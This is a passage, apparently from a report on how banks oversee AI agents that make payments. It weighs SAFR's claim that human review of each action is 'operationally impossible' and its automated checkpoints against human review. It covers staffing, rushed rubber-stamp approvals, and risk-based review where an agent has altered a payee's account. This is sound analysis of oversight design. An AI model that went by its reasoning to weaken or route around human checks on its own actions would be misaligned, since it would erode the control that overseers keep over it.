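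SAFR starts from the opposing premise, that agents act too fast for practical human intervention. Akka's *Industries — Financial Services*, a software vendor's page, quotes SAFR as calling traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible". Charltons Quantum compares SAFR's checkpoint to approval by a second person, except that code does the approving at machine speed.

Human review can fit inside the deadline for many bank payments. At 54 payments an hour, the six reviewers could check every one and almost never miss a cut-off. Review is impossible for a ten-second instant payment, and nearly impossible for the 15:00 peak unless the bank adds staff. An approval given in 30 seconds to clear a queue may be worse than none, because the bank's records will show that a person checked the payment and managers may relax other controls.

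Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often reviewers detect problems at busy times, which banks can measure, and on how much money banks could recover. Where the agent has changed the payee's account and the payment will be final, there is a strong case for human review even at a modest detection rate. For a £200 transfer to a supplier the bank has paid every month for three years, a fixed limit and a later sample check will probably protect the customer better than a hurried review at 17:35.
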